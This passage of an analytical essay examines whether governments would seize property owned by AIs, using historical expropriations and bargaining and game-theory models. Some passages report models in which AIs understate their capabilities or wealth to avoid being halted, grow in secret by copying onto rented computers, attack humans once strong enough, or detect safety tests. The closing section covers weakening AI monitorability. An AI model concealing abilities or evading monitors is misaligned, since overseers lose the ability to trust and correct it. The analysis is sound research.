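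The East India Company's shareholders received full compensation in the final takeover, so it was not an expropriation. The 1833 Act guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 percent a year from Indian taxes, and in 1874 the government bought them out at £200 for every £100 of stock. Much of the cost fell on Indians, who had no say in the arrangement.

The East India Company had a large army but never used it to resist Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where the courts could reach them, and its British officers had families and careers there. The Company also relied on the Royal Navy and on government loans. Its charter had to be renewed, usually every twenty years, which gave Parliament regular occasions to ask for more concessions. Parliament eventually took nearly everything without a fight, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions.

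### Statistical evidence on expropriation

A few famous cases cannot show what usually leads states to expropriate. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied oil nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. A VoxEU column by the same researchers adds that the second result holds whether institutions are measured by constraints on the executive or by the level of democracy. It also holds within a single country over time, so it does not just reflect lasting differences between countries.

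Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin's explanation involves two commitment problems. The government cannot commit to leave the company alone, and the company cannot commit to pay high taxes, according to *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, an earlier version of their study.

High prices can make nationalisation more attractive to a state, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a foreign company pays a fixed 30 a year to operate an oil field, and the state would lose a fifth of the income if it ran the field itself. When the price is low and the field earns 35, nationalising it would bring in 28, so the state prefers the 30. When the price is high and the field earns 100, nationalising it would bring in 80. Both sides would be better off if the company kept the field and paid the state 85. But if the state does not expect the company to keep paying that much once the threat of nationalisation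 has passed, it may nationalise anyway, and 20 of the income would be lost.

In this example, the state would seize the oil field even if the company never became more powerful, because the field is worth more to the state than the tax it can expect. That makes the seizure predation, even though both promises fail as they do in the theory of preventive war. An oil company that has already drilled its wells is also in a weak position, because it cannot move them.

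The result on institutions is less informative about motives, because weak courts and legislatures make it easier for a government to seize property either for its value or out of fear of its owner. A statistical test of whether governments seize property preventively would need to measure officials' expectations of how powerful each owner would become, separately from the property's value. Oil prices cannot separate the two, since a high price makes the field more valuable to the state and also gives its owner more money to spend on influence.

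The political scientist Stephen Kobrin studied takeovers of foreign firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1979 and saw many of them as attempts to gain control over the firms. Takeovers declined after the mid-1970s, which he attributed partly to governments' growing ability to tax and regulate the firms instead. China's treatment of Ant fits this explanation. It also suggests that a finance ministry with no other effective way to control an AI would be more likely to expropriate it.

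Overall, the evidence makes predation a better default explanation for a seizure than fear of a rival. The Templar case fits predation well and the oil data fit it better, but in the Yukos case the desire for assets is hard to separate from the fear of a rival. Apart from Bengal, the cases with the best evidence of fear ended in regulation or a slow transfer of control. An AI that owned a profitable company might therefore be at greater risk from a government short of money than from one worried about the distant future.

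### Limits of the comparison

All of these owners were people or organisations run by people, which gave governments ways to control them. Philip IV and Putin had the leaders arrested. Ma largely withdrew from public life after his speech. The East India Company's directors could hope for honours and seats in Parliament. To control an AI in a similar way, a government would need secure access to the computers running it, or something to offer that it valued.

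The imagined freight company would also grow much faster than the East India Company did. The East India Company's army doubled about every six and a half years between 1749 and 1778, which was fast for the time, while the freight company would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Parliament took over the East India Company in 1858, 91 years after first claiming part of its revenue. Parliament could correct a weak law at the next charter renewal, but a government facing an AI that grew this fast might not get a second attempt.

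A collection of past seizures is also weak evidence of how often fear leads to one. Suppose governments had feared the growth of 200 owners and expropriated 10 of them. A historian who studied only those 10 would find fear in every case, although it led to expropriation only 5 percent of the time. The other 190 would be hard to find, because a minister who worries about a company and then does nothing may leave no record. Some owners may also have avoided seizure by staying small, selling shares to the ruler's friends or moving abroad.

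A list of successful expropriations can mislead because it leaves out rulers who waited too long and those who tried and failed. Siraj ud-Daulah, for example, would not be on it. He seized Calcutta from the East India Company, but the Company retook the city and he lost Bengal.

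## Whether gains from trade remove the motive

A finance ministry that leaves the AI's freight company alone gets cheaper freight, more tax revenue and whatever else the AI produces because it expects to keep its earnings. Most of the calculations so far leave out these gains because they treat the benefits to be divided as fixed unless there is conflict. Salib and Goldstein think trade changes the answer, because they regard preventive conflict as a zero-sum problem and the rights they propose make both sides richer.

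Gains from trade do not necessarily remove the motive for expropriation. In Powell's model, peace is already better for the two sides together because conflict destroys part of what they are dividing, yet they can still end up fighting. Trade may prevent a seizure if the gains are large enough, but this also depends on who will receive them once the AI is stronger.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

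Salib and Goldstein begin with a single encounter between humans and AIs that have no legal rights. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't attack, 1,000 instead of 0 if it does), so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if neither had.

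An ordinary sale has the same structure if no court will enforce it. Suppose a seller owns goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. Each gets 3 if both keep the bargain, but the buyer would do better by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money and delivering nothing. Neither trusts the other, so they don't trade. A court removes the temptation by making whoever cheats pay damages, and contract rights would add this enforcement to dealings between humans and AIs.

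A single contract earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. But an attack happens only once, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Repeated trade thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

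Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just require more contracts. That is true only if the contracts are frequent. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and one contract a year, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.05 = 60. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the two sides would need at least 86 contracts a year. An economy with billions of contracts would easily exceed that, but the payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how the value of a typical contract compares with that of a successful attack.

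Even when cooperation is worth more than an attack, each side needs some trust that the other will cooperate. If an attack is worth 5,000 and long-run cooperation is worth 5,001, a side should cooperate only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the other will. That threshold falls to 50 percent if cooperation is worth 6,000, and to about 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. Trade therefore does much more for peace when it is worth twice as much as an attack than when it is worth only slightly more.

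Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could otherwise exploit weak AIs and keep everything the AIs produce, so giving up that opportunity would help convince AIs that humans mean to cooperate. But this would only show what humans want at the time, and cannot bind a later government that sees the balance of power moving against it.

Salib and Goldstein weaken the signal with another of their arguments. They reply to critics who fear that early rights would be irreversible by saying that if AIs did something frightening, such as trying and failing to disempower humanity, people would unite and the rights would not stop them from acting. They add that overriding AI rights would have lower moral stakes than overriding human rights, because the purpose of AI rights was human safety. They have in mind AIs that have already done harm,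 but a ministry acting on a forecast would also appeal to human safety, so an AI that read this passage would learn that its property is secure only as long as humans feel safe.

### The three-round game

The appendix to their article analyzes a smaller game with three rounds. In each round, a side can keep its contract, break it, or end the game by attacking. If only one side attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. If both keep the contract in a round, each adds 4 to its total, and if both break it, each adds 1.

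The article gives inconsistent payoffs for a round in which only one side cheats. In the text, the side that keeps the contract gets 3 and the cheat gets 2. The table of first-round choices implies the reverse, since the cheat finishes with 11 and the victim with 10, and each total includes 8 from two later rounds of cooperation. This does not affect the main result, because keeping the contract earns more than cheating under either set of payoffs. It earns 4 rather than 2 or 3 if the partner is honest, and 2 or 3 rather than 1 if the partner cheats.

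If both sides have cooperated for two rounds, each has 8 when the last round begins. Leaving out the option to cheat, their final totals are as follows, with the humans' total first:

| | AI keeps its contract | AI ends the game |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep their contract | 12, 12 | 0, 10 |
| Humans end the game | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither side gains by attacking a partner it expects to cooperate, since attacking yields 10 and cooperating yields 12. Working backwards from the last round shows that both can cooperate from the first round and finish with 12.

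Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the only risk-dominant equilibrium, which roughly means the safer choice for a side with no idea what the other will do. But with these payoffs, a side that thinks its partner equally likely to cooperate or attack can expect 6 from either choice, so neither is safer. Slightly larger gains from trade would make cooperation the safer choice.

The result also depends on how the game scores an attack. A side that attacks in round three gets 10 in total and gives up the 8 it has already earned. If it kept the 8, attacking would give it 18, which is more than 12. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and since each would foresee this, they would also attack in the second round and the first.

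Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem in their main argument by assuming that the game has no fixed last round, and they note that cooperation emerges only under that assumption. If each round of trade adds 4 indefinitely and δ is 0.95, future trade is always worth 80, however much the two sides have already earned, so an attack worth 10 is a poor choice at any point.

### What happens when the AI grows stronger

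In all these versions, the payoff from an attack is the same in the last round as in the first, and it is the same for both sides. The game therefore leaves out changes in power, which are the reason for preventive expropriation.

Changing one payoff in the three-round game reintroduces the AI's growing power. This change is an illustration and does not come from the article. Suppose that by round three the AI has become strong enough to get 20 by attacking, which ends the game, while humans cooperate. Every other payoff stays the same. If the AI expects humans to cooperate, it now prefers to attack, since 20 is better than 12. If it expects them to attack, it still prefers to attack, since 2 is better than 0. So it attacks in round three whatever humans do. Humans can foresee this, so they attack too, and each side gets 2.

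In round two, both sides know that continuing will lead to a total of 2. A side that attacks gets 10 if the other doesn't, and 2 instead of 0 if the other also attacks. Both therefore attack in round two and, by the same reasoning, in round one. They end up with 2 each instead of 12, although the AI is no stronger in round one than in the original game.

In the last round, humans could try to keep the peace by giving the AI 8 of their 12. The AI would then have 20 and no reason to attack, and humans would have 4 instead of 2. But in round one, humans can get 10 by attacking while the AI is still cooperating, so they would rather do that than wait for a peace worth 4. The finance ministry is in the same position.

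Trade gives much better protection when there is no fixed last round. If future trade is worth 80 to each side, the AI has no reason to attack when its payoff from attacking rises from 10 to 20, or even to 70. But if that payoff doubles every round while the gains from trade stay the same, it passes 80 in the fifth round. Both sides can work out when this will happen, so cooperation unravels as it does with a fixed last round. Peace lasts only if the value of trade grows about as fast as the payoff from attacking.

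*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar condition from a one-round game in which human authorities either trust an AI or pre-empt it. If the AI expects more from peace than from confrontation, mutual trust and mutual attack are both possible outcomes. If it expects at least as much from confrontation, the only possible outcome is that the humans pre-empt and the AI fights. Trade makes peace more valuable to the AI, but confrontation also becomes more valuable as the AI's power grows.

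Salib accepts much of this. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan (*AXRP* podcast, episode 44), he says that if everyone knows there will be a war at some future date, they will reason backwards and start it now, and that if one side is rising and the other falling, the side that prefers to fight today has an even stronger incentive. He thinks a distant or unpredictable end to trade is different, because if it is two million years away, both sides can act as if trade will never end. The disagreement is therefore about whether humans and AIs will run out of useful trade soon enough for today's officials to plan around it.

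An AI that expects humans to act on such forecasts also has a reason to hide how capable it is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* shows this in a model where humans decide whether to halt an AI whose goals they don't know.

The model, published in 2026, assumes that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable AI brings humans a gain of 10 if its goals match theirs and a loss of 100 if they do not, and that one in ten capable AIs has goals that do not match. Letting a capable AI continue is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so humans halt it. If capable AIs are rare enough, and concealment takes little effort and usually works, even the well-meaning ones pretend to be weaker than they are. An AI owner that expected the ministry to seize any company above a certain size would have a similar reason to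 understate its wealth, and the ministry would learn less about that owner from years of peaceful trade.

### Would a stronger AI still want to trade?

Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that human work can still have value to AIs that do everything better, though many people expect otherwise. In this theory, trade depends on what each side gives up to do a task. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

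They apply this to an imaginary AI that wants above all to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. The AI could maintain its own servers better than people could. But if computer chips limit its work, any chip it uses for maintenance could have been finding primes instead. It would find more primes by hiring people to do the maintenance and paying them with something that takes little computing to produce, such as a vaccine formula. As the AI gets better at finding primes, it gives up more by using its chips for anything else, so its growing ability can make trade with humans more valuable.

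The argument from gains from trade works only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that humans don't need. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve than to hire people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but suggest that a capable AI might solve an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource again.

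Filan raises two further problems. A task may be so hard to explain to a human that the AI would rather do it itself, and people could have a comparative advantage in some work and still earn too little to live on. Salib agreed with the point about wages on AXRP. People who could not live on their wages would depend on their property, which a much stronger AI might be able to take.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to gain by attacking. It would need to be confident of winning with trivial losses, before people could destroy the things it wanted, or else be so free of constraints that it had nothing to gain from trade. But they describe how an AI of moderate power could reach that point by receiving rights, trading peacefully and accumulating resources until it could attack without risk. Their main remedies are legal duties that stop AIs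 from turning wealth into power, and human defences that ensure an attacker would still suffer significant losses.

Even if an AI would have to be very strong before it preferred destroying humans to trading with them, that answers only part of a government's worry about its growing power. In Fearon's model, the rising party makes demands but does not try to destroy the other side. An AI that would always rather trade with humans than destroy them could still insist on lower taxes, more computing power and a greater share of what the trade produces, because comparative advantage gives it no reason to offer good terms.

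Salib's example of the United States and Guatemala has the same limitation. He points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but buys its coffee instead. This is some evidence that a strong AI might leave weak humans alone, but we can infer little from it about how the United States would treat Guatemala if it expected Guatemala to overtake it within ten years.

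Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But none of this evidence concerns a partner that is about to become much stronger. Germany was Russia's largest trading partner before 1914, yet German leaders still feared how strong Russia would become.

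### How much growth peace would require

The earlier numerical example shows how large the gains from trade would have to be to remove the motive. The AI's chance of winning a conflict rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after one period, conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Seizing now is worth 12.8 to the state. Now suppose that respecting the AI's property multiplies total output by G from the second period onwards, and that a seizure in the first period would prevent this increase.

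If the state makes the later offers, the AI must still get the 48 percent of future output that it could secure by force. The state keeps the other 52 percent, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.95 × 10.4G to it today. This is more than 12.8 if G is above about 1.19. If the AI makes the offers, the state gets only the 32 percent that it could secure by fighting. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 6.4G, and G has to be above about 1.94. The same calculation for other power shifts gives:

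| AI's later chance of winning | G needed if the state makes the later offers | G needed if the AI makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No growth needed | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 3.88 |
| 1.0 | 3.11 | No amount is enough |

In the bottom right case, the AI is certain to win and also makes the offers, so it can leave the state with nothing. The state can get at most the first period's benefits, worth 1, however rich the world becomes, so it would rather seize the property.

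Elsewhere in the table, modest permanent growth would be enough. In this example, permanent growth of about 2.5 percent a year is worth as much as a one-time increase of 94 percent, and about 0.8 percent a year is worth as much as an increase of 19 percent. If AIs with property rights added that much to growth, and the state would lose all of it by seizing their property, Salib and Goldstein's argument would hold even for a fairly large shift in power.

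The state might not lose all of the growth by seizing, though. Suppose it could hire replacement AIs afterward and still increase output by half. Seizing now would then be worth 18.88, and to deter it G would have to exceed 1.81 if the state makes the later offers, or 2.94 if the AI does. Growth may also strengthen the AI. If the profits that double output also raise the AI's later chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, then even without replacement AIs, a G of 2 is no longer enough when the AI makes the offers, because G would have to exceed 3.88.

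The results in the table also depend on the assumption that a later conflict destroys only the usual fifth of output and leaves the rest of the gains from trade intact. Salib and Goldstein expect conflict to destroy those gains entirely, whoever starts it. If so, the AI can secure only 9.6 by force later, however large G is. This helps the state if it makes the offers, because it can keep the whole gain, and G needs to be only about 1.10 to prevent a seizure. But if the AI makes the offers, it needs to leave the state only 6.4, which is what the state could secure by fighting over the smaller, pre-trade output. Peace is then worth 7.08 to the state at any level of G, so no amount of growth prevents a seizure.

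So the most important question is whether the state will still have bargaining power after the shift. *Against Coercion* (2026), another proposal for AI property rights, argues that a superintelligent AI would have rational reasons to stay loyal to an agreement once it had its rights. But an AI could be loyal in this sense, never breaking a contract or attacking anyone, and still leave humans almost none of the gains. The proposal would also give AIs inalienable ownership of the computing power they need to exist, which a worried ministry would especially want to take back.

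### Fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, defends AI-held property with an argument that, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, does not depend on AIs wanting something from humans. It is meant to work even if human labour is worthless and people live entirely off what they own. Assadi argues that AIs would leave that property alone because each would fear that its own would be taken next. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

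His main example is that the other 49 states don't take Alaskans' property. They could amend the Constitution to do so and would win any war that followed, so neither the law nor the risk of defeat explains their restraint. A seizure would frighten other owners and leave the 49 states with less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they build stop building. He gives the example of a restaurant owner who doesn't bother to clean the floors because they expect to lose the business tomorrow, in AXRP's *48* (2026), a later episode of the podcast that interviewed Salib.

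Assadi's historical example is War Communism in Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and tried to abolish private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this damage, so the figures overstate the effect of confiscation. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, while a preventive seizure would single out a few owners.

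A high cost of seizure deters only officials who expect it, and the officials behind War Communism expected to prosper. According to Trotsky, Lenin predicted that within half a year socialism would rule and Russia would be the greatest state in the world.

Filan's main objection is that AIs could distinguish between owners who do useful work and owners who don't, so taking property from idle humans would not threaten a working AI. Assadi answers that newer systems will eventually make every AI obsolete, so an AI that helped establish a rule that useless owners can lose their property could later lose its own under that rule.

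Filan also points out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi replies that most people have never considered this possibility, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. He also says that pigs don't reciprocate, since they don't respect anyone's rights either. He adds that his argument for leaving humans alone would be much weaker if humans were attacking AIs.

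### Would the same fear restrain a state?

Assadi's argument is about what AIs would do to humans, but Alaska is an example of humans restraining themselves, so the argument should also apply to governments. Other AI owners might respond to a seizure by investing less, hiding their assets or moving them abroad.

The prospect of lost output deters seizure weakly at first and more strongly as AIs come to own more. Suppose that after a seizure, AI owners would halve their output for fear of another. If they produce a tenth of national income, the country loses 5 percent of its income, and if they produce three fifths, it loses 30 percent. A government that wants to act before AIs become powerful would therefore act when the loss is smallest.

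Human owners have more political influence, but they may not feel threatened by a law that takes property only from AIs. Texans might worry about a law that took property only from Alaskans, because both are American citizens with the same rights. But humans will never become AIs, and if the law already treats AIs as a separate class of owner without political rights, human owners have little reason to expect the next such law to apply to them.

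American history suggests that a government can expropriate one group without making all other owners feel insecure. In the 1830s the United States took the lands of the Cherokee and other nations with which it had signed treaties, and white landowners did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi blames the removal on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the removal harmed Americans because other nations became less willing to trust their offers and later wars were worse. But that harm came from the people who had reason to fear being next, and the prospect of it did not prevent the removal.

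Assadi also cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by defending the rights of others, though Niemöller's example also shows how late someone can realize this.

The reason a government gives for seizing an AI's property could make human owners more or less nervous. If it says the owner may become too powerful to govern, the same reason could apply to a billionaire, a large company or a church. A government that wanted to reassure human owners would instead say that it seized the property because the owner is an AI, which is true of no human, even if its real concern was the owner's power. Courts might make that harder by asking for a general principle, which would give wealthy people grounds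 to oppose the seizure.

Assadi's argument is also weaker against partial seizures. He told AXRP that taking some of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, citing Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans. Jefferson wanted to give them farming tools and training in return for most of their land, then recognise their borders around the rest. Assadi calls this exchange a semi-coerced sale. If the state limited how much an AI may own and took only the excess, it would alarm other owners less than if it took everything.

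People would object more strongly if they had money at stake. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants from families of converted Jews. Foreign merchants had no reason to fear the Inquisition themselves, but they could not recover loans from imprisoned debtors, and they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Similarly, a pension fund that had lent money to the AI's freight company would lose money if the state seized the company, even if nobody on the fund's board thought human property was in danger. An AI might therefore protect its property from the state by borrowing from as many voters as possible.

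## Agreed limits on AI power and whether they could be checked

An AI owner could also protect its property by agreeing to limit its power. The finance ministry wants the freight company because of how powerful the AI may be in ten years. If the AI gave up some of that future power now, in a way it could not easily reverse, the ministry would have less need to trust the AI's promises.

### Bargaining over power itself

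In the basic models of preventive war, two sides divide benefits while the balance of power changes on its own. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side does not offer to limit its rise. The model has two periods and two kinds of goods: territory, which both sides value but which does not affect who would win a war, and military resources, which affect only the odds of winning. In each period, one side proposes how to divide both goods, and the other accepts or fights.

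If the two sides can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power causes war, as in Fearon's model. If they can also bargain over the resources, and each knows how strong the other is, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. In the proof, one side offers to leave the resources as they are and divide the territory according to the current odds of winning a war. The other side accepts because it gets at least what it could expect from a war, without the cost of fighting. The side making the offer also does better than by fighting, so it has no reason to provoke a war with a worse offer.

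In the earlier example, the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and fighting now is worth 12.8 to the state and 3.2 to the AI. If the AI's chance stays at 0.2, it can never get more than 3.2 by force. The two sides can then share the 4 that a conflict would have destroyed, and the AI ends up with between 3.2 and 7.2. The AI would prefer to reach 0.6 in peace, but the state would attack first.

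Peace can also hold if the AI grows a little. Its chance of winning can rise to about 0.47 if the state keeps the bargaining surplus in later periods, but only to about 0.22, barely above its starting level, if the AI takes the surplus.

Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets and scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and impose fines. Germany's economy could keep growing, but Germany could no longer secretly use that growth to build an army. This is the most useful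 precedent for AI-held property, because it let wealth grow while the materials needed for war were monitored.

Chadefaux chose these cases to show that states do bargain over power, so they are weak evidence of how often such bargains succeed. Successful bargains may be more common than they appear, because a state that expects its growth to cause alarm may quietly hold back. But the naval limits did not last. In 1930 a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a follow-up treaty that many in the army considered treason, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

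### Why such bargains can fail

Chadefaux's result depends on keeping the things people enjoy separate from the things that help them win wars, but money serves both purposes. Chadefaux shows that when an asset provides both benefits and power, war can return if the two sides value the future differently.

In an example with invented numbers, a state and an AI are dividing assets that yield 100 a year for two years. The state has an 80 percent chance of winning a conflict now, which would cost each side 5. The state cares equally about both years, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 5 = 155 to it. The AI expects a newer system to replace it after a year and cares only about the first year, so fighting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 to it.

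The AI will therefore insist on at least 15 this year, leaving the state with at most 85. Suppose an AI with 15 to invest would reduce the state's chance of winning next year to 60 percent. The AI could then expect 35 from fighting next year, so the state would have to leave it that much and keep 65. The state would get 150 over the two years, less than the 155 it expects from fighting now, so the state fights now.

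An AI that cared about both years would expect a total of 35 from fighting now. It could instead accept 13 this year, which might leave the state with a 65 percent chance of winning next year. The AI would then get 30 next year, for a total of 43. The state would get 87 this year and 70 next year, for a total of 157. Both would do better than by fighting.

The dangerous combination is thus a patient state and an impatient AI. An AI that never dies might be very patient, but one whose developer plans to replace it next year has little reason to accept less now in exchange for more later. Giving property-owning AIs some assurance that they will continue to exist could therefore make them easier to bargain with.

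Other rivals make agreement harder too. A side that weakens itself to reassure one opponent also becomes weaker against everyone else, and in Chadefaux's three-party model this can make fighting the better choice. If the freight AI accepts a limit that its competitors don't, it may lose customers to them. A government that limits its own country's AIs may worry about countries that don't limit theirs.

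Some sources of power are also hard to give up, such as soldiers' experience or an AI's knowledge. Chadefaux replies that knowledge matters mainly in combination with material resources, so the rising side can compensate by giving up more of those resources. For an AI, the main material resource is computing power. But each year, software improvements reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of more than six. To keep the freight AI at the same level of ability, somebody would have to take away about five sixths of its computers every year.

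The bargain is also easier to keep when it changes the odds immediately. Scrapping a battleship does this, and a replacement takes years to build. A promise not to build one leaves the odds uncertain unless somebody checks that the promise is being kept.

### Duties and caps for AI owners

Most of the limits scholars have proposed for AIs are promises not to build up power. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' private law rights conditional on duties not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and not to spend money on weapons or political influence. Another version of the rule would stop AIs from getting better at certain tasks that humans still do best, so that AIs would keep needing human work.

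These limits would be easier to enforce if AIs had further duties, similar to the duty of listed companies to publish accounts. An AI might have to log what it uses its computing power for, cooperate with monitoring, and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Ordinary damages would be a poor deterrent, because an AI that secretly improves itself may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much closer the breach brought the AI to being ungovernable. They accept that such penalties would seem severe, and that excessive ones could make lawful trade impossible. They also argue that very capable AIs would find the rules relatively easy to follow.

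However, regulators cannot collect more than the AI owns. Suppose an AI with assets of $5 million expects to gain $1 million from a secret upgrade. If regulators catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to deter the AI, which is more than it could pay. Even taking everything it owns would deter it only if regulators caught more than one breach in five. And if the upgrade would leave courts unable to enforce their rulings against the AI, no fine would deter it.

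Written limits would give an AI owner a way to avoid preventive seizure that it otherwise lacks. The AI could show that it has stayed within the limits, and if it broke them, it would be punished for something it had done. This protects the company only if the ministry thinks the limits are strict enough and can tell whether the AI is keeping to them.

Goldstein proposes a broader cap on how fast AI capabilities may grow and restrictions on using AI systems to improve AI systems. A cap that still allowed some growth would be open to Goldstein's own objection that even a limited right to self-improve shifts power. In the worked example, the state can tolerate a rise from 0.2 to 0.47 if it keeps the surplus. At the next negotiation, a state that looked only one year ahead would accept a rise to about 0.76, and a year later it would accept any further rise because it would have too little to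 gain from fighting. A state that foresees this has reason to refuse the first increase unless it is confident that the cap will stay in place.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest a protection that does not depend on the AI keeping its word. Humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. Suppose the system halved what the AI in the worked example could later secure by force, from 9.6 to 4.8. If the state keeps the surplus, a peaceful deal could then be worth up to 15.44 to the state instead of 10.88, so the state would no longer want to fight now. The system would have to be safe from accidents and from the AI itself.

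Duties on AI owners would not stop human developers from building stronger systems. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed limits on how capable AI systems may become.

Any deal between developers would be among humans, with no promises from AIs. It could still reduce the motive for expropriation because it would slow the growth of AIs' abilities, which confiscating their savings cannot stop.

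### When an AI could grow in secret

Chadefaux assumes that each side can see how strong the other is. This assumption seems to matter a great deal, because in Debs and Monteiro's 2014 model of power shifts, a side does not build up its power openly if it expects an attack in response. Kocher points out in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that this deterrence depends on the build-up taking time. A nuclear programme can take many years to produce a weapon, which gives a stronger state time to notice and strike first.

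The threat of seizure deters only the investments that inspectors can discover before they pay off, and an AI's investments would vary a great deal in how easily inspectors could do this. A large data centre takes a long time to build and uses enough electricity to attract attention. Training a new system can take only months, and an AI that copied itself onto rented computers might finish before an inspector arrived.

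Wealth alone need not cause alarm. Kocher gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to that of the United States in the 1980s. Neither built nuclear weapons or a powerful military, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. An AI that owns property might likewise reassure a government by not building military power, although both countries were American allies with American troops on their soil.

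When the stronger side cannot see what its rival is doing, it may attack a rival that is not building anything. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme, but he did not. The political scientist David Lake objected that officials were not uncertain, because nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. This matters for AI because better inspections can reassure officials who are unsure but may do little to reassure those who have already made up their minds.

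In the worked example, suppose the state is unsure whether the AI is secretly building up power, which would raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6. If the state keeps the bargaining surplus, peace is worth 16.8 to it when the AI is not building up and at most 10.88 when it is. Seizure is worth 12.8 either way, so the state seizes the property if it thinks a secret build-up is more than about 68 percent likely.

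If the AI takes the surplus, peace is worth at most 13.16 without a build-up and 7.08 with one. The state then seizes the property if it thinks the chance of a build-up is above about 6 percent. If its estimates were accurate, up to 94 percent of seizures just above that threshold would be mistakes.

Suppose the freight company's computers start using twice as much electricity. The ministry concludes that the AI is training a stronger version of itself and takes the company. Investigators later find that the computers were forecasting winter weather to plan lorry routes. The AI has lost its property over an innocent business decision, customers have lost a good service, and other AIs that own property have learned that obeying the rules may not protect them.

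A ministry might never discover that it had seized property because of a mistaken suspicion. An AI without property or computers will probably not become dangerous, even if it never would have, so officials could count every seizure as a success. An independent investigation after each seizure, with a duty to return the property and pay for the damage if the suspicion was wrong, would make mistakes easier to find. It would also give officials a reason to check more carefully beforehand.

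### Evidence on checking AI systems

Inspectors can count computer chips in a data centre, as they could count ships in a harbour. To enforce limits on an AI's power, they would also need to know what the AI can do and what it is using the chips for.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems before their release, published the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and colleagues define an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. A common monitor is another AI that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

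Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but inspectors can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards.

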